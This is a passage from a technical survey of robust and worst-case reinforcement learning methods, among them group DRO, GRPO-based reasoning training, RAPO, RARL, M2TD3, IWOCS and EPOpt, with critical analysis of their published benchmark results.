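The table gives worst-group accuracy, in per cent, for ordinary training, training with fixed weights that count all groups equally, and group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method and stopped training early.

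| Dataset | Ordinary training | Fixed weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA (hair colour in photos of faces) | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

On MultiNLI, fixed weights put too much emphasis on a rare group and did worse than no weights. Sagawa and colleagues also construct a non-convex example with two data points in which every fixed weighting leads to a worst-case loss of 1.0, although a loss of 0.6 is possible.

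Adaptive weights have little effect once a network fits all its training data, because every group's loss is then close to zero. On CelebA, ordinary training and group DRO both reached 41.1 per cent accuracy in the worst group when run to convergence with standard settings. A much stronger penalty on large parameters, which prevented a perfect fit, raised group DRO to 86.7 per cent and lowered ordinary training to 37.8 per cent.

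The convergence proof by Sagawa and colleagues covers only convex losses. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee for a non-convex case, training a single artificial neuron, even with arbitrary errors in the labels. Its algorithm comes within a constant factor of the best worst-group result.

### Language models learning to reason

In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) use adaptive weights when training language models to solve mathematics problems. The language model is the policy, and each attempted answer is an episode, or rollout. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns −1.

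The baseline is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method for reasoning. It samples four answers to each problem, subtracts their mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the four rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the answer.

Panaganti and colleagues group the problems by how well the current model does on them. For each problem, they track how often at least one of eight answers is correct (pass@8), and they sort the problems by this estimate into ten bins, from below 10 per cent to 90 per cent and above. A problem changes bins only when its estimate crosses a boundary by a set margin, so that noise doesn't move it back and forth.

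Two methods use the bins. One of them, Prompt-GDRO, keeps a moving average of the mean loss in each bin. It multiplies the advantages of a bin's answers by the exponential of 0.65 times that average, up to a limit of 15. It uses the mean, not the total, so a bin doesn't gain weight just because it contains many problems.

Rollout-GDRO changes the number of answers per problem and keeps the weights the same. Problems in each bin get between 2 and 12 answers, with an overall mean of 4, so the total number of answers stays the same. Averaging over n answers divides the variance of a problem's gradient by roughly n, so for a fixed total, the noise is lowest when n is proportional to the square root of the variance in the bin. If two bins are equally common and one has nine times the variance of the other, the best split is 6 answers and 2, which reduces the total variance by 20 per cent compared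 with 4 each. The algorithm learns the allocation by trial and error, with an adjustable penalty per answer to keep to the budget. The allocator's purpose is to give the policy a less noisy training signal, although Panaganti and colleagues call it an adversary.

The experiments used three Qwen3 base models, trained on about 14,100 problems and tested on the mathematics and science benchmarks MATH 500, AIME, AMC, Minerva, Olympiad and GPQA. The table shows overall pass@8 in per cent.

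| Model size (parameters) | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

The gains were 5 to 7 percentage points, or 9 to 13 per cent in relative terms, but they varied a lot between benchmarks. With Prompt-GDRO, the 4-billion model's mean accuracy on Olympiad problems rose from 30.5 to 41.0 per cent, while the 1.7-billion model's score on Minerva stayed at 14.6. All figures come from each run's best checkpoint, so they may overstate every method's accuracy.

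These scores are averages over problems, so they don't show whether the worst group improved. Panaganti and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy in a smaller experiment on the MATH benchmark. On a single attempt, it was 33.9 per cent with GRPO, 37.7 with a simpler form of group DRO and 39.6 with the moving-average version. The simpler form spread its weight over about 12 groups and the moving-average version over about 24.

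Prompt-GDRO's main effect may not be worst-case protection. It bins problems by the model's performance, so a problem leaves the lowest bin once the model learns to solve it, and only unsolved problems remain there. The loss is also a poor measure of difficulty. A problem's advantages always average zero, so by the published formula its loss is close to zero at the start of an update, whether the model nearly always solves the problem or nearly always fails. If all the sampled answers are wrong, every advantage is zero regardless of the problem's weight.

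Early in training, the weights favoured bins with higher success rates than the typical problem had, so they did not simply rise with failure rate. Panaganti and colleagues call the problems in these bins a learnable frontier. This suggests the method works largely as a curriculum, directing effort to problems the model is beginning to solve.

### RAPO: weights over an ensemble of simulators

Robust adversarial policy optimisation (RAPO), which Kim and Sreenath (2026) introduce in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, applies exponential weights to robot control. It uses an ensemble of simulators with different physical parameters, such as mass and friction. From a sample of states and actions, it computes one step in every simulator and asks the critic how good the resulting states are. Simulators that lead to worse states get more weight, by the same exponential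 formula as in the soft minimum. (Physicists call these Boltzmann weights.)

This takes much less compute than running full episodes in every simulator, but it is less accurate. If the critic's only input is the next state, its value estimate may not reflect the trouble a heavy load will cause for the rest of the episode.

Instead of fixing the temperature, RAPO fixes a budget for the KL divergence from the initial weights and searches for the temperature that uses it up. In the two-scenario example at θ = 0.5, temperatures of 1 and 4 correspond to budgets of 0.33 and 0.03. With a budget of 0.33, the worse scenario always gets a weight of 0.88, however small the difference in returns, and the best policy is exactly θ = 0.375. With a budget of 0.03, the adversary can't shift enough weight to B, and the best policy is θ = 1. The best policy changes at a budget of about 0.032. A fixed budget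 brings back the abrupt switch at a tie, which a fixed temperature replaces with a gradual compromise. Kim and Sreenath smooth the scores over time, which should soften the switch.

A second adversary acts within episodes. For each state and action, RAPO samples several possible next states from the weighted ensemble. The critic then learns from a soft minimum of their values, minus a small term for the budget, instead of from their average. A small network called AdvNet predicts the soft minimum's temperature for each state and action. In Kim and Sreenath's example, the mass of a pendulum is unknown. Strong torques are riskier if the pendulum is heavy, so AdvNet can learn to weight bad outcomes more heavily after such torques. Because this weighting can change at every step, it resembles an adversary that picks a new scenario during the episode.

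Kim and Sreenath compared RAPO with four other methods on a simulated walking robot: PPO (a standard policy-gradient method), PPO with domain randomisation, RARL, and EPOpt, which trains on the worst episodes. They scaled mass, inertia, friction and motor torque one at a time, from 0.5 to 1.5 times the normal value. Training covered only 0.8 to 1.2. Inside the training range RAPO performed about as well as PPO, and outside it RAPO's returns fell much less than the other methods' returns. The results were similar on three other simulated robots.

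Removing either the ensemble weights or AdvNet lowered returns outside the training range, and removing both lowered them most. The version without AdvNet still computed the within-episode temperature, but used a search cut short to save time. That comparison therefore tests whether AdvNet's predictions work better than a rough search, and does not test whether having a second adversary helps.

In a harder test, a simulated quadrotor had to move a load on a cable along a set path. In the unfamiliar conditions, the load and the cable were each twice the training maximum, and the random disturbances were stronger. Errors are in centimetres and exclude episodes that ended in a crash.

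| Method | Crashes, unfamiliar conditions | Error, unfamiliar conditions | Error, familiar conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPO | 0% | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| PPO with domain randomisation | 12% | 14.6 | 7.8 |
| EPOpt | 16% | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| RARL | 25% | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| PPO | 40% | 18.2 | 7.5 |

The difference in error is large, even though leaving out crashes favours the other methods. The crash rates are less certain. Kim and Sreenath say they are based on 20 episodes, but a single set of 20 cannot produce rates of 12 or 16 per cent. Even with no crashes in 20 episodes, the true rate could be as high as about 14 per cent.

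RAPO needs more computation per step than PPO, but the ensemble can be small. Enlarging it from 4 simulators to 16 raised the normalised return from 0.50 to 0.62 on a four-legged robot and from 0.72 to 0.78 on a hopping robot. Using 32 gave no further gain on either robot.

### Groups that absorb the weight

Adaptive weighting trains more on scenarios with low returns, even when more training can't raise them. In an experiment in *Focus on the Common Good* (2021), two groups had 450 training examples each and a third had 100. In one of the large groups, 20 per cent of the labels were wrong. Its loss stayed above the others, so group DRO eventually trained on that group alone. CGD, an alternative that accounts for how the groups affect one another, avoided this and had a lower worst-case error. Over six runs, the variance of the learned parameters was 0.32 with CGD and 1.88 with group DRO.

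The harm depends on the weighting rule. Suppose we add to the two-scenario example a scenario C in which every policy earns 2. With soft-minimum weights at τ = 1, C takes about three quarters of the weight near the optimum. Its gradient is zero, so the steps shrink to about a quarter of their previous size, but A and B still balance at θ = 0.407.

Multiplicative weights have no such limit, because the gap accumulates over rounds. With η = 0.01, A and B together have less than a ten-millionth of the weight after 1,000 rounds. Any policy is then almost optimal for the mix, so an approximate training method may return one that fails in A or B. The theorem of Chen and colleagues still holds, since no policy can guarantee more than 2, but it no longer ensures good performance in A and B, where training could help. Using regret instead of returns would stop C from gaining weight, since no policy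 does better there.

### Groups that hide failures

If a group contains many scenarios, its average return can hide failures. Suppose a designer groups boxes by mass. The policy earns 90 with every light box. With heavy boxes it earns 100 on 95 per cent of floors and 0 on the other 5 per cent, which are slippery, so its average is 95. The light boxes then get more weight, although all the failures involve heavy ones. Even an exact minimum over the two group averages would be 90, although the policy earns 0 in some scenarios.

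Making heavy boxes on slippery floors a separate group would expose the problem, if the designer knew to look for it. But smaller groups provide less data. In one of Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds models, accuracy was 15.4 percentage points lower on test images than on training images for the smallest group, compared with 1.0 point lower for the largest. Adding a term to each group's loss that is larger for smaller groups raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent and lowered average accuracy from 96.6 to 93.7 per cent.

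In a simulator, the designer can generate more episodes for a small group, but every extra group adds another return to estimate in each round.

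## Searching for the worst scenario in a large set

RFPG could find the exact worst case among 131,000 models because it had their transition probabilities and most of the models shared them. A robot simulator usually offers neither advantage, and its masses and frictions vary continuously. Training methods for these continuous scenario sets keep a few guesses at the worst scenario and improve them while the policy changes. The guesses can come from a second neural network that disturbs the robot, or they can be points in the space of masses and frictions or a list of scenarios that grows during training.

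### A second network as the adversary

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which Lerrel Pinto and colleagues published in 2017, trains two networks. One controls the robot. The other observes the robot's state at every time step and applies forces to its body, within fixed limits. On a one-legged hopping robot, for example, it pushes the foot. The adversary's reward is the robot's reward with the sign reversed, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train it. Training alternates between two phases:

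1. Keep the adversary fixed and train the policy to do well against its forces.
2. Keep the policy fixed and train the adversary to lower the return.

In RARL, a scenario is a complete rule for pushing the robot, so Ω contains every such rule the adversary's network can represent. The limits on the adversary's force determine how much protection the policy can learn. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), a suite of standard test problems, limits each force component to between −3 and 3, with up to six components per robot.

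Alternating between full best responses can diverge, as the game f(x, y) showed. Tanabe and colleagues point out a second weakness, which remains even if each phase stops early. The policy's critic does not receive the adversary's choice as an input. When the adversary changes its behaviour, the same action in the same state produces different returns, and nothing in the critic's inputs accounts for the difference. Both networks therefore learn in an environment that keeps changing.

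### Groups of adversaries

A single adversary that follows a gradient can settle in a local minimum, and the policy then learns to resist only one kind of disturbance. Robustness via adversary populations (RAP), a method from 2020, trains the policy against several adversaries at once.

Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, analyse how many adversaries a group needs. Consider first a group of fixed adversaries drawn at random, and a single policy. Let s be the probability that a random adversary lowers the return to within ε of the true worst case. All m members miss this target with probability (1 − s)^m, so the group succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ if

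m ≥ log δ / log(1 − s).

The probability s is usually unknown, and it can shrink quickly as the number of uncertain parameters grows. Suppose the target covers a tenth of each parameter's range. With one parameter, 29 random draws give a 95 per cent chance of hitting it. The same chance takes about 3,000 draws with three parameters and about 30 billion with ten.

Dong and colleagues also argue that a number of adversaries proportional to 1/ε is sufficient if the adversaries differ enough from one another. However, their theorem gives this number as a minimum group size, and the number needed can still grow exponentially with the number of parameters.

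The practical method, ROLAH, trains the adversaries as well as the policy. In each round it runs the policy against all m adversaries and trains only the k that cause the lowest returns. It then trains the policy on its average return against those k. With k = 1, the problem has the same solutions as the original worst-case problem, so using a group of adversaries only makes the search easier.

A larger k changes the objective by averaging over several adversaries, which reduces the influence of the most extreme one. Dong and colleagues recommend this when the adversary's limits are too generous, for example when it can give a helicopter physically impossible properties. In their robot simulations, ROLAH did better than RAP, which averages over the whole group. Averaging over the whole group can remove the protection altogether. If one adversary picks scenario A in the two-scenario example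 and the other picks B, training on both equally is the same as domain randomisation.

### Searching with the critic

Tanabe and colleagues' method, M2TD3, represents a scenario by its parameters, such as the masses of the torso and one leg. It extends TD3, a widely used actor-critic algorithm, by giving the critic the scenario as an extra input. The critic, Q(s, a, ω), estimates the return in scenario ω after action a in state s. The slope of Q with respect to ω shows which change in the masses would lower the return fastest. M2TD3 can follow this slope without running extra episodes or needing derivatives from the simulator.

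M2TD3 keeps five candidates for the worst scenario. Training works as follows:

1. At the start of each episode, the algorithm draws a scenario. During the first 100,000 time steps it draws from the whole of Ω. Later it draws from the neighbourhoods of the candidates, favouring those that have recently been the worst.
2. It stores every time step together with the scenario in which it occurred.
3. After each time step, it takes 100 stored steps and moves Q(s, a, ω) towards r + γQ(s′, π(s′), ω).
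4. At every second time step, it computes the average of Q(s, π(s), ω) over the 100 stored states for each candidate ω, and selects the candidate with the lowest average.
5. It moves the policy a small step up the slope of this average and the selected candidate a small step down. The other candidates stay where they are.
6. It replaces a candidate with a random scenario if the candidate is within a distance of 0.1 of another one, or if its share of recent selections is 5 per cent or less.

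Step 4 uses states from all the stored episodes, which introduces error because a robot with a heavy leg would not reach the same states as one with a light leg. Running every episode in the selected scenario would remove this error, but the critic would then have no data about the rest of Ω and could not be used to find a new worst case. To balance these concerns, M2TD3 samples widely at first, then reduces the spread around the candidates tenfold over the first half of training.

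Keeping several candidates is useful because the worst scenario can jump from one part of the set to another. On HalfCheetah 1, a running robot with unknown ground friction between 0.1 and 4.0, the lowest return occurred at friction values of 0.1, 0.5 and 4.0 at different times during training. The selected candidate was near 0.1 or 4.0 early in training and near 0.5 later. A single candidate would have had to move across most of the range each time, possibly through scenarios with higher returns.

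Tanabe and colleagues measured the benefit on InvertedPendulum 1, in which a cart balances a pole of unknown mass. One candidate gave a worst-case return of 577, five gave 822 and ten gave 907. The standard errors were around 100, so the improvement from one to ten is fairly convincing, but the difference between five and ten could be noise. Without the rule that replaces rarely selected candidates, five candidates did no better than one, with a return of 541. Dropping the distance rule did not lower the return, which was again 907. All these figures come from one task with a single uncertain parameter, where bad scenarios are easier to find than they would be with several.

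### M2TD3 against domain randomisation

The full comparison covered 19 tasks using six simulated robots, with ten training runs per method on each task. M2TD3 had a higher worst-case return than domain randomisation on 13 tasks and a lower average return on 13, though not the same 13. The table shows a selection of the results, with the number of uncertain parameters after each robot's name.

| Task | M2TD3, worst | Domain randomisation, worst | RARL, worst | M2TD3, average | Domain randomisation, average |
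|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant 2 (four legs) | 4,130 | 1,640 | −1,770 | 5,440 | 6,320 |
| InvertedPendulum 1 | 822 | 318 | 153 | 966 | 932 |
| Walker 3 (two legs) | 1,940 | 1,320 | 0 | 4,270 | 4,480 |
| Hopper 3 (one leg) | 284 | 210 | 164 | 850 | 1,500 |
| HumanoidStandup 2 | 65,000 | 73,100 | 57,800 | 97,000 | 106,000 |
| Small HalfCheetah 1 | 5,270 | 6,760 | −520 | 6,000 | 8,110 |

Ant 2 has a very wide scenario set, in which the mass of one front leg ranges from 0.25 to 75 times its normal value. On InvertedPendulum 1, domain randomisation did well for most pole masses but badly for light poles, and those poor results hardly affected its average.

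On Small HalfCheetah 1, which has a narrower friction range than HalfCheetah 1, domain randomisation's worst return (6,760) was higher than M2TD3's average return (6,000). M2TD3 had therefore failed to find a policy with a much higher robust value, rather than giving up average return for protection. The same happened on Small Hopper 1. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that when returns vary little across the scenario set, raising the average also raises the minimum, and the average is easier to optimise.

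RARL's results need some qualification because Tanabe and colleagues adapted the method. Their adversary chose fixed masses and frictions instead of forces, and they built RARL on DDPG, an older algorithm than TD3. With TRPO, the algorithm used in the original work, RARL's worst return on Ant 2 was −115 instead of −1,770, still much worse than the 1,590 of ordinary TD3 trained only on the normal robot.

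To separate the effect of the search from that of the underlying algorithm, Tanabe and colleagues also built their method on DDPG. This version achieved a higher worst-case return than RARL on all 19 tasks, so the search mattered. But it beat domain randomisation, which used TD3, on only 7 tasks, so the choice of underlying algorithm can matter as much as the choice of adversary.

A variant called SoftM2TD3 trains the policy on an average of the candidates, weighting each by how often it has recently been the worst. Its worst-case return was higher than M2TD3's on 9 tasks and lower on 10.

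### A growing list of worst cases

M2TD3 changes the policy and the scenario together. IWOCS, short for incremental worst-case search, separates the two jobs. Zouitine and colleagues describe it as a sequence of ordinary training problems:

1. Train a policy and a critic in one starting scenario.
2. Build a combined policy from all the critics so far. For each action in each state, take the lowest value that any critic gives, and choose the action for which this lowest value is highest.
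3. Search Ω for the scenario in which the combined policy has its lowest return.
4. If this return matches the value that the critics predicted, stop. Otherwise, train a new policy and critic in that scenario, add them to the list and go back to step 2.

The environment stays fixed within each training run, so the policy doesn't have to adapt to a changing adversary. The search in step 3 also has a fixed target, because the combined policy doesn't change during the search.

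In a small test, an agent had to cross a grid by one of three corridors with wind of unknown strength. IWOCS found the worst case in two rounds, and its value matched that of robust value iteration. This case is easy because stronger wind makes every route that uses a corridor harder, so once the search has found the strongest wind, training for that scenario alone is enough.

For robots, IWOCS trains each policy with SAC, another standard actor-critic algorithm. It searches for the worst scenario with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that samples scenarios and shifts its sampling towards those with the lowest returns. Each search runs for six generations of 100 scenarios. In each state, each critic estimates the value of its own policy's action, and the system follows the policy with the lowest estimate.

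A critic trained on a heavy robot may be unreliable in states that only a light robot reaches, so IWOCS also trains a network for each listed scenario to predict the next state. If the prediction for the latest move is wrong by more than a threshold, the system ignores that scenario's critic and policy. If it ignores all of them, it uses a fallback policy trained with domain randomisation.

The prediction check also helps identify the scenario. A light robot moves differently from a heavy one after the same action, so a poor prediction is evidence that the robot is not the one on the list. This gives the combined policy one step of memory, which M2TD3's policy lacks. As Grand-Clément's three-state example showed, even one informative outcome can greatly increase what a policy can guarantee.

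### How much better IWOCS is

Zouitine and colleagues tested IWOCS on the 11 tasks from Tanabe's set that have two or three uncertain parameters and a full-sized scenario set. They took the other methods' results from Tanabe and colleagues. To put the tasks on one scale, they converted each worst-case return v to

(v − v_TD3) / |v_M2TD3 − v_TD3|,

where v_TD3 is the worst-case return of ordinary TD3 trained on the normal robot. TD3 therefore scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1 on every task. The last column shows a version of IWOCS that searches a grid instead of using CMA-ES.

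| Task | Domain randomisation | IWOCS | IWOCS with grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant 2 | 0.02 | −0.27 | 0.27 |
| Ant 3 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 1.13 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 1.10 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Hopper 2 | 0.87 | 6.34 | 6.52 |
| Hopper 3 | 0.73 | 4.64 | 4.94 |
| HumanoidStandup 2 | 1.14 | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| HumanoidStandup 3 | 0.86 | 1.12 | 1.18 |
| InvertedPendulum 2 | 0.15 | 2.82 | 2.82 |
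| Walker 2 | 0.71 | 1.23 | 1.34 |
| Walker 3 | 0.65 | 2.10 | 2.33 |
| Mean | 0.70 | 1.88 | 2.04 |

Zouitine and colleagues report that IWOCS did best on 7 of the 11 tasks, including HalfCheetah 2, where only the grid version came first. IWOCS with CMA-ES therefore led on 6. Its mean of 1.88 depends heavily on the two Hopper tasks. Without them, the mean is 1.08, about the same as M2TD3.

The scale makes a gain look large wherever M2TD3 improved little on TD3, but the gain on Hopper 2 is real. The other methods' returns imply that a score of 6.34 there is a worst-case return of about 3,200, compared with 533 for M2TD3. On InvertedPendulum 2, a score of 2.82 corresponds to a return of about 1,000, which is what ordinary TD3 earns on the normal pendulum.

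On Ant, IWOCS did worse than M2TD3, and on Ant 2 worse even than ordinary TD3. Zouitine and colleagues suspect that the extreme scenarios make the robot's movements so chaotic that training a policy for any one of those scenarios fails. IWOCS combines the policies trained on individual scenarios, so it can't be expected to do well if those policies are poor.

IWOCS also had a higher average return than both M2TD3 and domain randomisation on all nine tasks other than Ant. Zouitine and colleagues attribute this partly to the fallback policy, which is used when a scenario resembles none on the list.

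The comparison is not entirely even. IWOCS used SAC, whereas the other methods used TD3 or DDPG. All methods had the same 4 or 5 million training steps, but this did not include IWOCS's search. In each round, the search evaluates 600 scenarios for each of ten possible thresholds. With one episode of up to 1,000 steps per evaluation, this can add another 6 million steps. M2TD3's search uses only the critic, so it needs no extra episodes.

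### Where the minimum rule fails

IWOCS combines values that are each optimal for a different scenario. In the two-scenario example, each action is worth 0 in its bad scenario, so the two actions tie with a lowest value of 0. Whichever action the rule picks guarantees only 0, although θ = 0.375 guarantees 3.75. The predicted value and the actual worst-case return are both 0, so the result passes the stopping test.

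The rule takes the minimum for each action separately, using scenario B for action 1 and scenario A for action 2. This treats the list as if it were rectangular by state and action. But no single scenario is bad for both actions, so mixing the actions helps.

The values can also be too optimistic. Suppose the agent can first choose between leaving, which pays 2 in both scenarios, and playing the two-scenario game. A policy trained in A earns 10 by playing, and one trained in B earns 6. The rule therefore gives playing a value of 6, and the agent plays instead of leaving. But each value is computed as if the agent knew the scenario when it played. It doesn't, so the combined policy picks one action and guarantees 0, when leaving would have guaranteed 2. The stopping test now detects the mismatch between 6 and 0, but the worst scenario is already on the list, so another round changes nothing.

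Zouitine and colleagues acknowledge that the values on the growing list always converge, but not necessarily to the robust value. For example, in four of their ten runs on HumanoidStandup 2, the second search returned the same scenario as the first and IWOCS stopped, with its worst-case return still at 56,700. The other six runs found new scenarios and finished between 68,800 and 74,600.

### Adversaries that are too weak or too strong

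If the search misses the worst scenario, the policy is left unprotected against it. On InvertedPendulum 1, RARL learned to balance poles of some masses but not the most difficult ones. An adversary that can change the wrong things has a similar effect. In NR-MDP, another method from the RRLS comparison, the adversary partly overrides the robot's motor commands. On all five robots tested with unknown masses and frictions, the resulting policies had a lower worst-case score than policies trained with ordinary TD3.

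M3DDPG has the opposite problem. It comes from research on several interacting agents, and Tanabe and colleagues adapted it to a single robot with an adversary. Like M2TD3, it has a critic that takes the scenario as an input, but the two train the critic towards different targets:

- M2TD3: r + γ Q(s′, π(s′), ω)
- M3DDPG: r + γ min over ω′ of Q(s′, π(s′), ω′)

Tanabe's method, M2TD3, assumes that the scenario stays the same after the current step. M3DDPG assumes that the adversary chooses the worst scenario again at every step, so its values include combinations of scenarios that no real robot could produce. With DDPG as the underlying algorithm for both, the worst-case return on Ant 2 was 950 for Tanabe's method and −250 for M3DDPG. Tanabe's method did better on 17 of the 19 tasks.

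Even an adversary with the right powers can make training harder. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) studied this in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, using an adversary that slightly distorts what the robot observes. They assumed the distortions are too small to change which action is best, so some policy is optimal both with and without the adversary. In principle, then, robustness need not reduce performance when the adversary is absent.

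In practice it lowered returns a lot. The table shows the return without any disturbance and the lowest return under six kinds of attack for three methods: PPO, PPO trained against the strongest adversary it can find, and BAR-PPO, which uses a milder adversary.

| Robot | PPO, undisturbed / worst attack | Strongest adversary, undisturbed / worst attack | BAR-PPO, undisturbed / worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
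| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Training against the strongest adversary improved the worst case on every robot, but lowered the undisturbed return by 32 to 72 per cent. Li and colleagues attribute this drop to the shape of the objective. The worst-case return is close to the ordinary return for robust policies and far below it for fragile ones. If fragile policies lie between a mediocre robust policy and a good one, the adversary creates a valley of low return that gradient ascent cannot cross. In a small example with two states and two actions, gradient ascent reached a poor solution from about a third of the starting policies.

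BAR-PPO's adversary searches for the distortion that most changes the policy's action probabilities, rather than the one that most lowers the return. This still discourages fragile policies but creates shallower valleys. BAR-PPO also mixes in some ordinary training, but much of the improvement comes from the milder adversary. Without the ordinary training, using the milder adversary instead of the strongest one raised undisturbed returns by 75 to 156 per cent and worst-case returns by 4 to 209 per cent.

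The assumption behind this study does not hold for unknown masses and frictions, where even a perfect optimiser may have to lower the average to improve the worst case. But the results on Small HalfCheetah 1 suggest that some of the drop in the average there also comes from difficult optimisation.

### Results from newer benchmarks

*RRLS* compared the methods again on the three-parameter versions of five robots, with TD3 as the underlying algorithm for all of them. It used the same scale as the IWOCS comparison, with TD3 at 0 and M2TD3 at 1. Domain randomisation had a mean worst-case score of 0.52 and RARL had 0.33. RARL did better than domain randomisation on Ant and HumanoidStandup, and worse on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker. On average returns, domain randomisation scored 1.68 and RARL −0.30, so RARL improved on TD3 in the worst case but did worse than TD3 on average.

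RARL scored 0.44 on Ant 3, compared with −1.28 in the earlier results with DDPG. This supports the suspicion that the underlying algorithm caused much of RARL's poor performance in 2022. Many of the differences between methods are uncertain. On HumanoidStandup, for example, Zouitine and colleagues report a spread of 3.3 for M2TD3 over ten runs, more than three times its lead over TD3.

*RRLS* and Robust-Gymnasium, a similar suite, still have few users, according to the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024). In the broadest comparison so far, *RobustRLlib* (2026), Chen, Hu and colleagues tested 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms under 220 disturbances, including changes in physics, sensor errors and delays. The robust methods led by 10.3 points at the mildest level of disturbance but by only 5.1 at the most severe, on a scale set by reference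 returns for each task.

When the physics changed, domain randomisation combined with SAC did best among the methods that learn in a simulator. The RARL agents it was compared with used PPO or TRPO, so part of the difference may again be due to the underlying algorithm. The benchmark includes neither M2TD3 nor IWOCS. Its scores are also averages over disturbances, which favours domain randomisation, so a method with a better worst case could still rank lower.

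Chen and colleagues also combined several disturbances. For both of the strong robust methods they tested this way, the combination lowered the score more than any one of them did alone, to less than half its undisturbed level. A search that varies one parameter at a time can therefore miss the worst scenario, even if it finds the most harmful value of each parameter.

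## Learning from the worst episodes

A policy can also learn from its own failures, without searching for bad scenarios. The simulator draws scenarios at random, as in domain randomisation, and the algorithm updates the policy only on the episodes with the lowest returns. The aim is to raise the tail average, which lies between the mean and the worst case.

### The tail average

The tail average at fraction ε is the mean of the worst ε of outcomes. Its technical name is conditional value at risk (CVaR). Let q(u) be the u-quantile, the level that a fraction u of the outcomes do not exceed. Then

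CVaR_ε = (1/ε) ∫₀^ε q(u) du.

At ε = 1 this is the ordinary mean, and as ε approaches 0 it tends to the lowest outcome. In the earlier example, one policy earns 100 in 95 per cent of scenarios and 0 in the rest, and another earns 90 in all of them.

| Fraction ε | Tail average, 100 or 0 | Tail average, always 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 90 |
| 0.2 | 75 | 90 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 90 |
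| 0.05 | 0 | 90 |

A designer who picks any fraction below 0.5 will therefore choose the second policy.

Unlike the robust value, the tail average depends on how likely each scenario is. A policy that earns 100 in 99.9 per cent of scenarios and 0 in the rest has a robust value of 0, but its tail average at ε = 0.1 is 99. This weakens Harsanyi's objection, because a very unlikely disaster no longer determines which policy is chosen. But the designer has to supply a distribution over scenarios.

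The tail average is also the lowest average return that an adversary can cause by changing the scenarios' probabilities, if it may multiply each by at most 1/ε. In the two-scenario example with equal probabilities, the adversary can put all the weight on one scenario when ε is 0.5 or less, so the tail average equals the robust value. The robust policy, θ = 0.375, remains the best up to ε = 0.8, where the adversary can give B a weight of at most 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, the weight B has in the hardest mix. Above 0.8, the best policy is θ = 1.

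### EPOpt

Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, applied the tail average to robots with unknown physical parameters. Each update has four steps:

1. Draw 240 scenarios from the designer's distribution.
2. Run one episode of the current policy in each.
3. Keep the fraction ε of the episodes with the lowest returns.
4. Take one policy-gradient step on those episodes alone.

With ε = 0.1, the policy learns from the worst 24 of 240 episodes. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that learning was unstable if they used a small ε from the start, probably because an untrained policy needs its few good episodes to learn what works. They therefore used all episodes for the first 100 updates, which amounts to domain randomisation, and switched to the chosen ε for the next 100.

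The method also needs a baseline, a predicted return that the algorithm subtracts from the actual return before each update. Without one, performance fell quickly after the switch to ε = 0.1. Even a poor episode on these robots can have a positive return, so an update based on raw returns makes its actions more probable. In ordinary training the better episodes outweigh this effect, but here the algorithm discards them.

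The main test used a one-legged hopping robot with unknown torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia. Torso mass ranged from 3 to 9, with a mean of 6. The table shows returns over a grid of these parameters. The policy in the first row trained only in the average scenario.

| Training | Episodes kept per update | Mean | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
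| Average scenario | all | 1,710 | 352 | 414 | 1,323 |
| ε = 1 | 240 | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 3,461 |
| ε = 0.5 | 120 | 3,122 | 984 | 1,196 | 3,430 |
| ε = 0.2 | 48 | 3,097 | 1,527 | 1,833 | 3,362 |
| ε = 0.1 | 24 | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,286 |
| ε = 0.05 | 12 | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,939 |

Varying the scenario alone nearly doubled the mean. Lowering ε from 1 to 0.1 then reduced the mean by 5 per cent and more than doubled the 10th percentile. Keeping the worse half of the episodes gave no benefit. At ε = 0.05, the mean and the 10th percentile were both lower than at 0.1, though the 5th percentile was slightly higher. This may be partly because gradients from only 12 episodes are noisy.

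Rajeswaran and colleagues use the 10th percentile as a stand-in for the worst case, so these figures do not give the robust value. Later results were less favourable. In Kim and Sreenath's quadrotor test, policies trained with EPOpt crashed about as often as those trained with domain randomisation.

The trained hopper policy also worked under some changes that were not part of its training. When Rajeswaran and colleagues fixed the torso mass at 6 during training and varied only the other three parameters, the policy still worked for a broad range of masses, though the range was narrower than when they varied the mass too.

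A poor distribution over scenarios is a bigger problem for the tail average than for the robust value, and EPOpt can correct it with data from the target robot. In one test, the target was a simulated robot whose mass and friction were very unlikely under the initial distribution. EPOpt found a good policy after 11 episodes on the target, whereas ordinary training from scratch would have taken more than 20,000.

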